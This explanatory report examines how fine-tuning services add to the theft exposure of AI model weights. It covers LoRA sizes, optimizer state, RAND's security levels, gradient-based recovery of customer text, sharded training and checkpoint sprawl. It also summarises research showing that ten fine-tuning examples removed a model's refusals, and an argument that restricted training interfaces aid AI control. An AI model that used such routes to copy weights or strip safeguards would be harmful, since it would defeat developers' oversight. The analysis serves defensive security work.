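# How fine-tuning and adapter-serving services add to the exposure of AI model weights

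## Fine-tuning services and the weights they hold

A fine-tuning service lets a customer take an AI model that another company built, train it further on the customer's own examples, and use the changed model over the internet. Several of these services work on closed models, whose developers do not publish the parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The provider has to let outsiders change a model without letting them, or anyone who breaks in through their accounts, copy it. Fine-tuning also brings customer data, settings and sometimes code close to the model, and each job creates new files that someone has to store and guard.

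### Weights and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that specifies how to multiply and add them. The developer finds the weights by training the model. Software runs the model on a great deal of text, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights.

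The running example here is a model with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers (successive stages of calculation) and a width of 8,192, which means the layers represent each fragment of text as a list of 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer in about 19 minutes.

Stealing that file amounts to stealing the model. Getting the program needed to run it is a small obstacle, since free software runs many model designs and the details of a particular design fit in a short configuration file. A thief still needs machines to run the model on, but avoids the data collection, failed experiments and training run. The developer permanently loses control of the stolen copy. It can cancel a stolen access key the same afternoon, but it cannot switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's machines, see what people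 ask it, or stop its new holder from training away its refusals.

Plain inference, the ordinary use of a model to answer requests, needs the weights but does not change them. A server loads them from storage and keeps them in the memory of its accelerators (the graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic). When a prompt arrives, the server splits it into fragments, or tokens, turns each into a list of 8,192 numbers, and passes the lists through the 80 layers, multiplying by each layer's weights. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The server picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because inference leaves the weights unchanged, the provider can load the same read-only file on every server, for every customer. Fine-tuning, by contrast, requires a process that produces new weights and stores them.

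### One job from upload to endpoint

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* shows that a customer can run a fine-tuning job with a few requests. The customer first uploads a text file with at least ten example conversations, one per line, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should have given. A second request starts the job and specifies the file, a training method and a base model, which can be one of OpenAI's own or the output of an earlier job.

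OpenAI's machines then load the base weights (the parameters the customer starts from), run the examples through the model, and adjust the weights to make answers like those in the file more likely. One full pass over the file is an epoch. OpenAI's sample job ran for ten epochs on a tiny file, training on 1,700 tokens in total, and finished about 15 minutes after the customer created the job. Larger jobs run for hours.

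OpenAI's fine-tuning service saves a checkpoint, a stored state of the model, at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three. Customers can call any of them, which helps when later epochs have taught the model to recite the training examples instead of generalising from them. OpenAI calls each one a "full model checkpoint". The term means that customers can use the checkpoint like any other model, but it doesn't establish whether its file holds every weight or only the part that training changed.

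Before a fine-tuned model goes live, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories of harmful or sensitive output and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category. These tests check what the model writes and do not help keep its weights secret. The customer then receives a model name that begins with "ft:", but no file of weights. The customer's software uses this name in place of the base model's name to send prompts to the tuned model and get answers back.

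The provider stores both the developer's base weights and the weights fine-tuned for the customer. A thief who gets the base weights has the developer's product. Theft of the fine-tuned weights harms the customer first, because they reflect the customer's data and effort. Whether it also harms the developer depends on how much of the base model the stolen file contains.

The job above is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the right answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a way to score answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the platform samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores each with a grader (a program or a second model that returns a number), and updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In OpenAI's worked example, the model learns to answer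 security questions about a fictional company. Half of the score comes from an exact match on a verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half comes from another OpenAI model, which rates the written explanation between 0 and 1. The method can only strengthen abilities the model already has, so a model that never gets a task right will not improve.

In a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the provider runs a lot of inference during training, and the customer supplies a scoring procedure as well as data. Google has a similar service in preview for its Gemini models. Customers can write the scoring procedure in Python, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

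### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised and reinforcement jobs differ in where the training signal comes from, and either kind can use full fine-tuning or train an adapter. Full fine-tuning changes all the base weights and produces a complete new model, which is another 140 GB in the running example. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained to correct the base weights, which stay frozen. Adapters are usually built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

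Consider one weight matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted matrix is the sum:

W' = W + BA

The 16 is the adapter's rank. A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. The correction therefore depends on only 16 combinations of the input, however long the training runs. LoRA assumes that a customer's task needs little more than that. The low rank keeps the adapter small, since A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W.

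In the running example, four square matrices in each of the 80 layers get such a pair. That makes 320 pairs and 83,886,080 parameters, or about 84 million. At 2 bytes each the adapter takes up 168 MB against 140 GB for the base, roughly 830 times less, and the gigabit connection that needed 19 minutes for the base would move the adapter in under two seconds. (Real models vary. Many use narrower matrices in some of these places, which makes the adapter smaller still.)

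An adapter only corrects the base model's weights, so someone who steals just the 168 MB file gets the customer's asset but still needs the base model to run it. If the provider adds the adapter to the base weights and stores the sum W' in place of W, the resulting merged checkpoint is a full-size model that runs on its own. Training an adapter also requires the whole base model, because the machines must run the examples through all 70 billion frozen parameters to work out how to change A and B.

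The fine-tuning method depends on the service. Google offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. For closed Gemini models, Google Cloud lists an "adapter size" setting, which ranges from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1 to 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This setting looks like LoRA's rank, though Google does not call it that there. OpenAI tells customers of its supervised service that their data will update the model's weights, but does not name the technique.

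### Who offers it in late 2026

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service, while OpenAI is shutting down its self-serve one. On 20 November 2026 Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, along with tuning checkpoints and continuous tuning, which lets customers further train a model they have already tuned. Customers can also tune some closed models on a cloud that the developer does not own. Microsoft Foundry offers tuning of OpenAI models, and in February Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers, according to a post by its employee davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Amazon Bedrock offers tuning of Anthropic's Claude, according to the technology writer Paul Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*.

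OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform in stages. The first four dates below appear in the August 2026 version of *Deprecations*, its list of retirements. OpenAI added the last date in the autumn.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer create jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
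| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and several older models shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, and their tuned versions with them |

In May, OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep answering requests until it retired their base models. That summer, the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lines had no full retirement date. In a notice on 14 October, OpenAI set one, eight days after new training jobs end. By that date it will have shut down every base model that its supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning guides name. It has already shut down o4-mini, the only model listed for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI writes that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

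There is no sign of a replacement on OpenAI's public fine-tuning platform. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no models or features to it during the wind-down. Consistent with this, the entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* from June to early November 2026 cover the releases of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families but mention no fine-tuning for them. Google's November announcements of three newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, do not list tuning as a feature either. Judging by the public lists, customers are training models at least a step behind the newest ones. That limits which weights these services handle, though older models can still be worth stealing.

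OpenAI's stated reasons are about demand and cost. In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting has become cheaper and faster than training, and that it therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. This explanation suits Sawers's publisher, Tessl, which sells tools for working with models through context and evaluation, but the quoted words are OpenAI's. OpenAI does not mention the security of weights in those passages or in its own notice.

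Falling demand for the self-serve product also does not necessarily mean less training overall. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, an AI monitoring company, who argues that a small group of firms with their own machine-learning teams now trains more than ever, while everyone else has turned to prompts and tools. Ending a service does not necessarily delete its files, either. OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, and the definition sets no date for deleting the stored weights.

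## What counts as added exposure

An inference service already holds a closed model's weights in storage and on every server that runs the model, where some of the provider's staff and software can read them. A thief could therefore target the weights even if the provider offered no fine-tuning. Any claim that fine-tuning makes theft more likely needs this baseline for comparison and a countable measure of exposure.

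### Four counts

Exposure has four parts: the places where someone could read the weights, the identities that can read them, the inputs that outsiders control in those places, and the routes by which the weights could leave. A place is a storage location or a machine's memory that holds the weights in usable form. An encrypted file does not count until something decrypts it. An identity is any person, program or service account with permission to read the weights.

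Added exposure is the change in these counts when a provider that has sold only inference starts to offer fine-tuning of the same model.

| Count | Inference only | What fine-tuning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Model storage, inference servers | Training machines, saved checkpoints |
| Identities | Loading and inference programs, the staff who run them | Training and checkpoint-writing programs, the staff who debug failed jobs |
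| Outsiders' inputs | Prompts, settings such as answer length | Training files, training settings, graders |
| Routes out | Answers, sometimes token probabilities | Training metrics, checkpoint transfers, downloads where the provider allows them |

The four counts do not add up to a score, because a thousand inference servers with the same software and controls all pose much the same problem, while one forgotten storage folder may be easier to steal from than any of them. The counts also differ for the two assets. Base weights were already exposed before anyone offered fine-tuning, so only the increase counts as added exposure. A customer's fine-tuned weights did not exist before the job, so all of their exposure is new.

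Misuse of fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour is a separate problem from exposure of its weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that researchers made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests using only ten training examples and less than $0.20. They used the public fine-tuning interface and had no direct access to the parameters. The paper concludes that such interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That may be right for misuse, but a customer who trains away a model's refusals does not change any of the four counts. The provider still holds the only copy of the weights, and it can read the logs and switch the tuned model off.

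### RAND's study of weight theft

RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of that name, sets out how attackers might steal the weights of leading models and what it would take to stop them. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 attack vectors, which range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and estimates how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match those classes:

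- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically.
- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups.
- **SL5** should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged it out of reach in 2024.

RAND lists security measures for each level as a rough guide rather than a standard. Its experts agreed much more about the lower levels than about SL4 and SL5.

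RAND does not estimate how much risk a fine-tuning service adds. It lists five environments in which a company has to protect weights, and it puts customer fine-tuning in the same one as ordinary inference, public API deployment. Several of its attack vectors apply directly to training, though. One is extra copies of the weights that are less protected than the main copy, such as forgotten checkpoints left over from training jobs. From SL2 upwards, a company has to prevent or track down copies that break its rules, and at SL3 it keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. A service that stores a complete model after every job works against these measures unless the provider protects each of those files as well as it protects the original.

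### From more programs to more risk

The argument that fine-tuning raises the risk of theft has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fine-tuning service runs more programs that read the weights than an inference service does.
2. Customers influence what those programs do.
3. Some of that influence could turn into read access.
4. The controls on inference do not cover every new route out.
5. So the risk of theft rises, unless the provider adds controls to match.

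More programs read the weights in fine-tuning because of how training works. Even an adapter job needs the whole base model, and its software also calculates corrections and saves its progress, which an inference server doesn't need to do. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." At SL3, RAND wants any code that touches the weights to be simple and to rely on as little outside code as possible. It expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review at SL4 because they depend on so many other packages.

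Fine-tuning customers have more influence over a service than inference customers do. An inference customer's text reaches the model only as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Fine-tuning customers send files that a program must parse and settings that alter how the job runs, and in some reinforcement jobs they send code. Their influence also outlasts the request, because the job leaves behind a file that other programs later load. If that file is malformed or malicious, it could cause trouble on a machine that the customer never contacted.

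The step from influence to read access is the weakest part of the argument because it is only a claim about what could happen. RAND's evidence consists of flaws in common components. In December 2023, researchers disclosed that missing input checks in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used package for running models, let attackers execute their own code. A flaw called LeftoverLocals, disclosed a month later, let one process read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. Documented failures of isolation between customers also support this step. But RAND also lists a flaw in TorchServe, a program for serving models, so inference software has the same kind of weakness. In none of these examples did anyone steal base weights through a fine-tuning job. RAND's experts largely agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

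The last premise depends on what normal traffic looks like. An inference server receives and sends text, so a transfer of many gigabytes stands out and the provider can block it. At SL4, RAND proposes a hardware limit on all data leaving the protected machines, and suggests 5% of the size of the weights per year as a possible ceiling. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 7 GB a year, so one full checkpoint, at 140 GB, would use up twenty years' allowance. The provider can keep checkpoint storage and the servers for tuned models inside the protected boundary, or it can exempt checkpoint traffic from the limit, but a thief could then hide stolen weights in that traffic. The limit would do little to protect a customer's adapter, because a 168 MB adapter could leave at the permitted rate in about nine days.

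The claim that fine-tuning and adapter-serving services add exposure is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much they add. RAND's feasibility scores do not provide such an estimate, because they rate each attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences and do not compare a company that offers fine-tuning with one that doesn't.

### Shared engines, dedicated machines and open weights

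How the counts change depends on the design of the service. When adapters are trained inside a shared engine, one loaded copy of the base model serves several customers' jobs. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, uses LoRA to run several jobs in parallel on shared hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. If a provider did this with a closed model, the number of places holding the base weights would barely depend on the number of customers, and each job would produce only small files. The concern is that data from many customers would pass through a process that could read the base weights and everyone's current adapters, so one flaw there could expose all of them.

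Full fine-tuning on dedicated machines reverses this. No other customer's data enters the process, but the number of places that hold the weights grows with every customer, because each job loads its own copy of the base model and writes out complete models. If a provider kept three full checkpoints for each of ten customers, it would hold 30 working models totaling 4.2 TB, and a thief would need only one of them. The security of the base weights then depends less on the isolation between customers and more on how well the provider secures its storage.

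When the base model is open-weight, most of the added exposure of the developer's weights isn't worth counting. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model. The customer's fine-tuned weights still need protection, and for a fully fine-tuned model that means the whole file. Some companies, such as Google, tune both open-weight and closed models. If the two kinds of job share credentials, storage or a network, an attacker could use a job on an open-weight model as a route to a closed one, so the identity that runs the job may add exposure even though the base model doesn't.

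### When the inference fleet dominates the risk

A provider might object that fine-tuning hardly matters if thieves are likely to get in through inference anyway. The provider may run thousands of inference servers, open to the public at all hours, and only a few training machines.

Some invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance per year of stealing the weights through the inference fleet and, independently, a 1% chance through the training machines. The chance that at least one attempt works is

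1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9%

so fine-tuning adds less than one percentage point. Now suppose the provider improves its inference security until that chance falls to 0.5%. The total becomes

1 − (0.995 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

and about two thirds of it comes from training. The training machines are no worse than before, but they have become the easier way in.

The objection is therefore strong for a provider with weak general security, which would do better to fix its passwords and access controls first, but it weakens as the provider's security improves. RAND similarly warns that different kinds of attack can act as independent paths to the weights, so heavy investment against one does not make up for a gap in another. Real paths are not fully independent. If one stolen administrator's account opens both the inference and the training machines, the training machines add less exposure than they would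 if each required a separate break-in.

### A training interface in place of direct access

The other objection compares a training interface with what it would replace inside an AI laboratory, which is often researchers' direct access to the weights. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that replacing this access with an interface like Tinker's would make theft harder. It gives an "informed guess" that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do so with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. A script that can load the weights can also save a copy to disk, and its author can then move that copy elsewhere, in pieces if necessary.

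Tinker splits the work differently. The user's program runs on an ordinary computer without accelerators and contains the training data and the loss function, the formula that turns the model's errors into a number for training to reduce. Thinking Machines' servers hold the model. The program controls training through a few calls, which Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists along with functions for saving and loading the training state:

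- **Create a training client.** The server attaches a new LoRA adapter to the chosen base model.
- **`forward_backward`.** The program sends examples and specifies a loss. The server runs the examples through the model, works out how each adapter parameter should change to reduce the loss, and accumulates these corrections.
- **`optim_step`.** The server applies the accumulated corrections to the adapter.
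- **`sample`.** The server generates text from the adapted model.

A supervised job repeats `forward_backward` and `optim_step` until the user is satisfied. In a reinforcement job, the user's program calls `sample`, scores the answers on its own machine, and sends them back with their scores for training. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* describes built-in losses for both kinds of job. With these losses, `forward_backward` returns the log-probability of each target token, a measure of how likely the token was under the model. Users can also write their own loss, but a custom loss receives only the examples and their log-probabilities. The user's code can therefore shape the training in detail without receiving any base weights as input. At the end, the user can download the trained adapter.

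Redwood Research thinks that these calls are flexible enough for most of the research that leading companies do. The main exception is the study of a model's internal workings, which needs direct access to the weights. Even if 10% of researchers kept that access, the security team would have far fewer people to watch. Researchers could still try to break into the servers behind the interface, but Redwood considers those much easier to defend than weights that researchers can already read. Two of the four counts therefore fall. Far fewer identities can read the weights, and the routes out are limited to what the interface returns instead of anything a script can do.

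RAND had recommended something similar in 2024. At SL3, even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving only trusted researchers access to two functions. One runs inputs forward through the model and returns the final layer's results, and the other takes corrections for the final layer and passes them back to the inputs. RAND also describes interfaces that only look restricted. If a function returns a single weight by its position, someone can copy the whole model by calling it enough times. An interface that accepts an arbitrary loss function and returns the result is just as easy to abuse, presumably because the "loss" could be one of the weights. Tinker's custom losses prevent that simple attack because they receive only log-probabilities, although returned numbers can still leak some information about a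 model.

RAND suggests either a physically isolated network or a strict limit on output for researchers who need to run arbitrary code on the weights. At its example limit of 400 KB per hour, stealing the 140 GB model would take 40 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will compress each weight to 4 bits, which cuts the file to 35 GB and the time to ten years.

RAND does not rule out fine-tuning even at SL5. It describes a hypothetical tamper-proof device that could run and fine-tune a model but could not output its weights. The hardware would restrict the loss function and other settings so tightly that nobody could reconstruct the weights from all the requests the device was likely to handle in its lifetime. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left open how to stop extraction through gradients, the corrections calculated during training.

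Tinker shows that an interface of this kind is practical, but not whether it would keep a closed model secret, because Tinker's customers train open-weight models. Others have built on the same calls. Baseten, another hosting company, offers them with a function for downloading checkpoints, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that accepts either LoRA or full-weight sessions. In a full-weight session, every saved state is again a complete model, whatever the interface hides from the user.

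The objection holds for a laboratory that moves its own researchers from direct weight access to such an interface, but only if it withdraws their old permissions. If researchers can still run their scripts on the weights, the interface is one more program that reads them. The objection does not hold for a company that opens the interface to the public on a closed model, because those customers never had access to the weights.

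## Weights, gradients and optimizer state during training

The provider's machines repeat a short cycle called a training step hundreds or thousands of times, whether a customer uploads a training file or sends calls like Tinker's. Each part of the step puts something different in memory: the developer's model, the customer's model, or the customer's text in a form that an attacker can sometimes turn back into words.

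### One training step

The machines first run a batch of examples forward through the model, as they would in inference. This uses the weights to produce activations, the intermediate lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. An inference server can drop most activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but a training machine has to keep them for the second half of the step. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights occupy 3 GB, but training it on 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each needs about 60 GB for activations. Discarding most of the activations and recalculating them later cuts that to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

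The program then compares the model's predictions with the customer's answers and works backward from the last layer to the first. For every trained parameter, it calculates a gradient, which measures how the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. After that, it no longer needs the activations.

Finally the optimizer, the procedure that changes the weights, uses the gradients. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter w: m, the average of its recent gradients g, and v, the average of their squares. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, trains its closed Nova models with a version of Adam. With the sample settings for Nova 2.0 in AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and leaving out some small corrections, each step is:

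m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − 0.00001 × m / √v

Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so a typical step moves a weight by 0.00001 or less. Changes this small are often lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to 0.02 rounds back to the old value. The optimizer therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of every trained weight, updates that copy, and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

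### Sixteen bytes per trained parameter

Rajbhandari and colleagues add up what this costs in memory. Training with Adam in mixed precision, meaning 16-bit calculation with 32-bit bookkeeping, takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per trained parameter, not counting activations. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. For the 70-billion-parameter model and its 84-million-parameter adapter, it gives:

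| In memory | Bytes per trained parameter | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB | 0.17 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | 0.34 GB |
| Average gradient (m) | 4 | 280 GB | 0.34 GB |
| Average squared gradient (v) | 4 | 280 GB | 0.34 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1.12 TB | 1.34 GB |

A LoRA job also holds the 140 GB of frozen base weights, but no gradients or optimizer state for them. It therefore exposes the base model in the same form as a 16-bit inference server does. All the extra training state belongs to the customer's adapter.

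Full fine-tuning holds eight times as much data as that inference server, including two complete copies of the model. The larger copy, the 32-bit weights, is easy to overlook because engineers usually count it as part of the optimizer state, which sounds like scratch data. A provider that guards its optimizer files less strictly than its model files could be under-protecting a complete model at higher precision than the one it serves.

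### How much precision matters to a thief

Providers can shrink a model for inference by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The running example takes up 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Anyone with the 16-bit weights can make the 4-bit version, but nobody can undo the rounding to recover the original weights.

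A quantized copy still runs and answers questions, which is enough for a thief who wants to use the model or sell access to it. RAND advises assuming that thieves will compress weights to 4 bits, which implies that the compressed weights would still be worth stealing, but this is a planning assumption rather than a measurement of what a thief would lose by compressing them.

Further training is harder because rounding would erase ordinary training steps. If a group of weights ranges from −0.04 to 0.04, its 16 levels lie about 0.005 apart, some 500 times the size of the Adam step above. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by leaving the 4-bit base frozen. For each layer, the software expands the stored weights to 16 bits, does the calculation and discards the expanded copy. Gradients pass through the base to a higher-precision adapter.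 Dettmers and colleagues reported that the method matched 16-bit fine-tuning on their benchmarks and could train a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB accelerator.

With QLoRA, a thief who steals a 4-bit copy of a model can still adapt it cheaply. A provider that serves a model at 4 bits can also train customers' adapters against the same 4-bit weights (about 36 GB in all for the running example), which avoids putting a higher-precision copy on its training machines. However, a thief could move the smaller file faster, in about five minutes at one gigabit per second instead of 19.

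Holding weights at more than 16 bits during fine-tuning adds very little to the developer's exposure. If a job starts from a 16-bit file, the training program makes its 32-bit copy by padding each number with zeros, which a thief could also do. Any nonzero digits that later appear in the padding come from the customer's own training. The difference that matters to the developer is therefore between 16 bits and the precision the inference servers use. Some providers serve at 16 bits, so their training machines hold no more precise a copy than their inference servers do. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for a training tool, describes an option for exporting weights for serving in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. If the inference servers run a 4-bit model and the training machines load a 16-bit one, fine-tuning exposes a more valuable copy as well as an additional one.

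### Resuming a stolen job

Someone who steals the optimizer's two running averages along with the weights can continue a training job from where it stopped. To restart it exactly, they would also need the job's position in the training file and the state of its random-number generator, which NVIDIA's tool also saves.

Stealing Adam's averages, m and v, saves a thief little work, because old values fade from them quickly. With the Nova 2.0 settings above, less than 0.01% of the old m and about 0.6% of the old v remain after 100 steps, so a thief who starts again with empty averages soon has nearly the same state. AWS's sample for Nova 1.0 uses a slower average for v, in which 37% of the old value remains after 1,000 steps, but training programs routinely start from empty averages and make small updates at first. Without the weights, m and v cannot be used to answer prompts. The 32-bit copy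 of the weights is the part of the optimizer state worth stealing, if the job trained all the weights.

### What gradients reveal about customer data

Gradients carry traces of the text that produced them. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W to give outputs Y. The gradient for W is then

∇W = Xᵀ · ∇Y

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the first layer those inputs come from embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker who knows the embeddings can check which tokens could have produced the sums.

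Mixing many examples in one batch makes it harder to reconstruct training text from gradients, though larger batches protect less than researchers once assumed. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, use the gradient to shortlist likely tokens and assemble candidate sentences from them. They then calculate the gradient each candidate would have produced and look for the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. They tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, using batches of 16 film reviews, each cut off at 512 tokens. Their reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording is recovered in the right order, compared with 32 for DAGER, the best earlier method they tested. They report recovering meaningful text from batches of up to 128 examples.

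LoRA does not prevent such attacks, even though its gradients are far smaller. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from the gradients of the adapter matrices alone. In one example, it reconstructs short messages from two users word for word: a question about the minimum wage and a misspelt note about dieting.

AWS offers batches of 32, 64 or 128 examples for Nova 2.0, which is within the range that Li and Li tried. However, each example can be up to 65,536 tokens long, 128 times the limit in their experiments. A customer who trains on short support messages is closer to the tested conditions than one who trains on long contracts.

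Both papers study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. The attacker is the server that collects their gradients, and it knows the model. The larger difference is that a fine-tuning provider already has the customer's file, so it does not need to reconstruct it. Li and Li's attack also uses the model's embeddings and weights, so an outsider who intercepted only the gradients of a closed model could not run the attack as published. An intruder inside the training process has all of these, but could usually read the batch directly.

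Gradients therefore matter most when they reach places the training file does not, such as debugging logs, a network, or a process that holds the base model and serves several tenants. Successive checkpoints could pose a similar problem. Li and Li also tested an attacker who sees only how the weights changed after several updates, and that attacker still recovered a substantial amount of text. A thief with two checkpoints saved a few steps apart would have comparable information, though a real job may run many more steps between saves. Adding noise to gradients is a standard defence, but Li and Li tested it only in a preliminary way. They did not test full differential privacy, which also limits how much any one example can contribute to an update.

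### Shards, interconnects and periodic checkpoints

The 1.12 TB of a full fine-tuning job is too large for any single accelerator. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 80 GB of memory, so the job would need at least 14 of them before counting activations. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari and colleagues propose one way to divide the work. Each accelerator processes different training examples but permanently stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. With 64 accelerators, each shard of the 1.12 TB is 17.5 GB.

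Dividing the weights among 64 accelerators does not protect them as splitting a secret among 64 holders would. An accelerator needs a layer's complete weights to calculate that layer, so it collects the missing shards from all the others. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the communication volume of this operation, called an all-gather, as (N − 1)/N times the size of the data for each of N devices. In the running example, each accelerator receives about 138 GB of the 140 GB of weights during one forward pass, and again during the backward pass. It normally discards each layer after use, but malicious software on one accelerator could keep the layers and assemble the whole model in a single training step. Someone listening on the links between machines could do the same, unless the provider encrypts that traffic.

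Other ways of dividing a training job expose less on each device. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds its own group of layers and passes only activations to the next, so an intruder on one device gets only those layers. But accelerators in the same machine share an operating system, and someone who controls it may be able to read the memory of all of them.

AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* lists two machines for supervised fine-tuning of Nova Micro, four for Lite and six for Pro, each with eight H100s. Evaluating a finished model takes one machine. LoRA greatly reduces the training state, but these recipes use as many machines for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, so it does not reduce the number of machines that work with the base weights.

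Training state can also be stored outside the accelerators. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes extensions of ZeRO that also use a machine's ordinary memory and solid-state disks. This saves expensive accelerator memory but adds places where weights may be stored, and disks keep their contents when the power goes off.

Most jobs save their progress to recover from a crash. In NVIDIA's tool, each accelerator writes its own shard of the weights and optimizer state, and a script saved alongside the shards can join the weights into a standard model file. By default the tool keeps every intermediate checkpoint, and it also saves one when it receives a normal shutdown signal. In the running example, each checkpoint from a full fine-tuning job could contain 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB, because it leaves out only the gradients. An adapter job's checkpoint would be about 1.2 GB and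 contain no base weights.

Customers can influence how many of these files exist. AWS's sample Nova 2.0 job runs for 100 steps, saves a checkpoint every ten steps, and keeps the best five. Customers can change all three numbers. With the sample settings, a full fine-tuning job on the running example could keep 4.9 TB of training state.

AWS reports that it trained its latest Nova models with a system that recovers from failures without periodic checkpoints, and that the system cut downtime by more than 80% in internal studies. AWS presents this as a gain in speed, but a provider could also use such a system to write fewer copies of the weights to storage. Customers who want to compare versions from different points in a job would still need some checkpoints.

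### Nova Forge and its early checkpoints

Most fine-tuning services let customers start from a finished model. In *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), AWS announced a service that also lets them start from versions of Nova that Amazon saved partway through training. Customers can then train those versions with LoRA or change all the weights.

Amazon trains Nova 2.0 in four stages. It first pre-trains the model on trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step (0.00001 in the formula above). It then gradually lowers the rate, extends the length of text the model can handle, and finally trains the model to follow instructions and behave safely. The documentation names 14 checkpoints across Nova Micro, Lite and Pro 1.0 and Nova Lite 2.0, but only four are finished models. An inference service for the same products would need only those four, so Nova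 Forge is the only reason the other ten are reachable on customers' training jobs.

This weakens the argument that the inference fleet accounts for most of the risk anyway, because the fleet holds no copies of the ten earlier checkpoints. Amazon presumably kept them in its own research storage, but loading them for outside customers' jobs gives attackers new places to steal them from.

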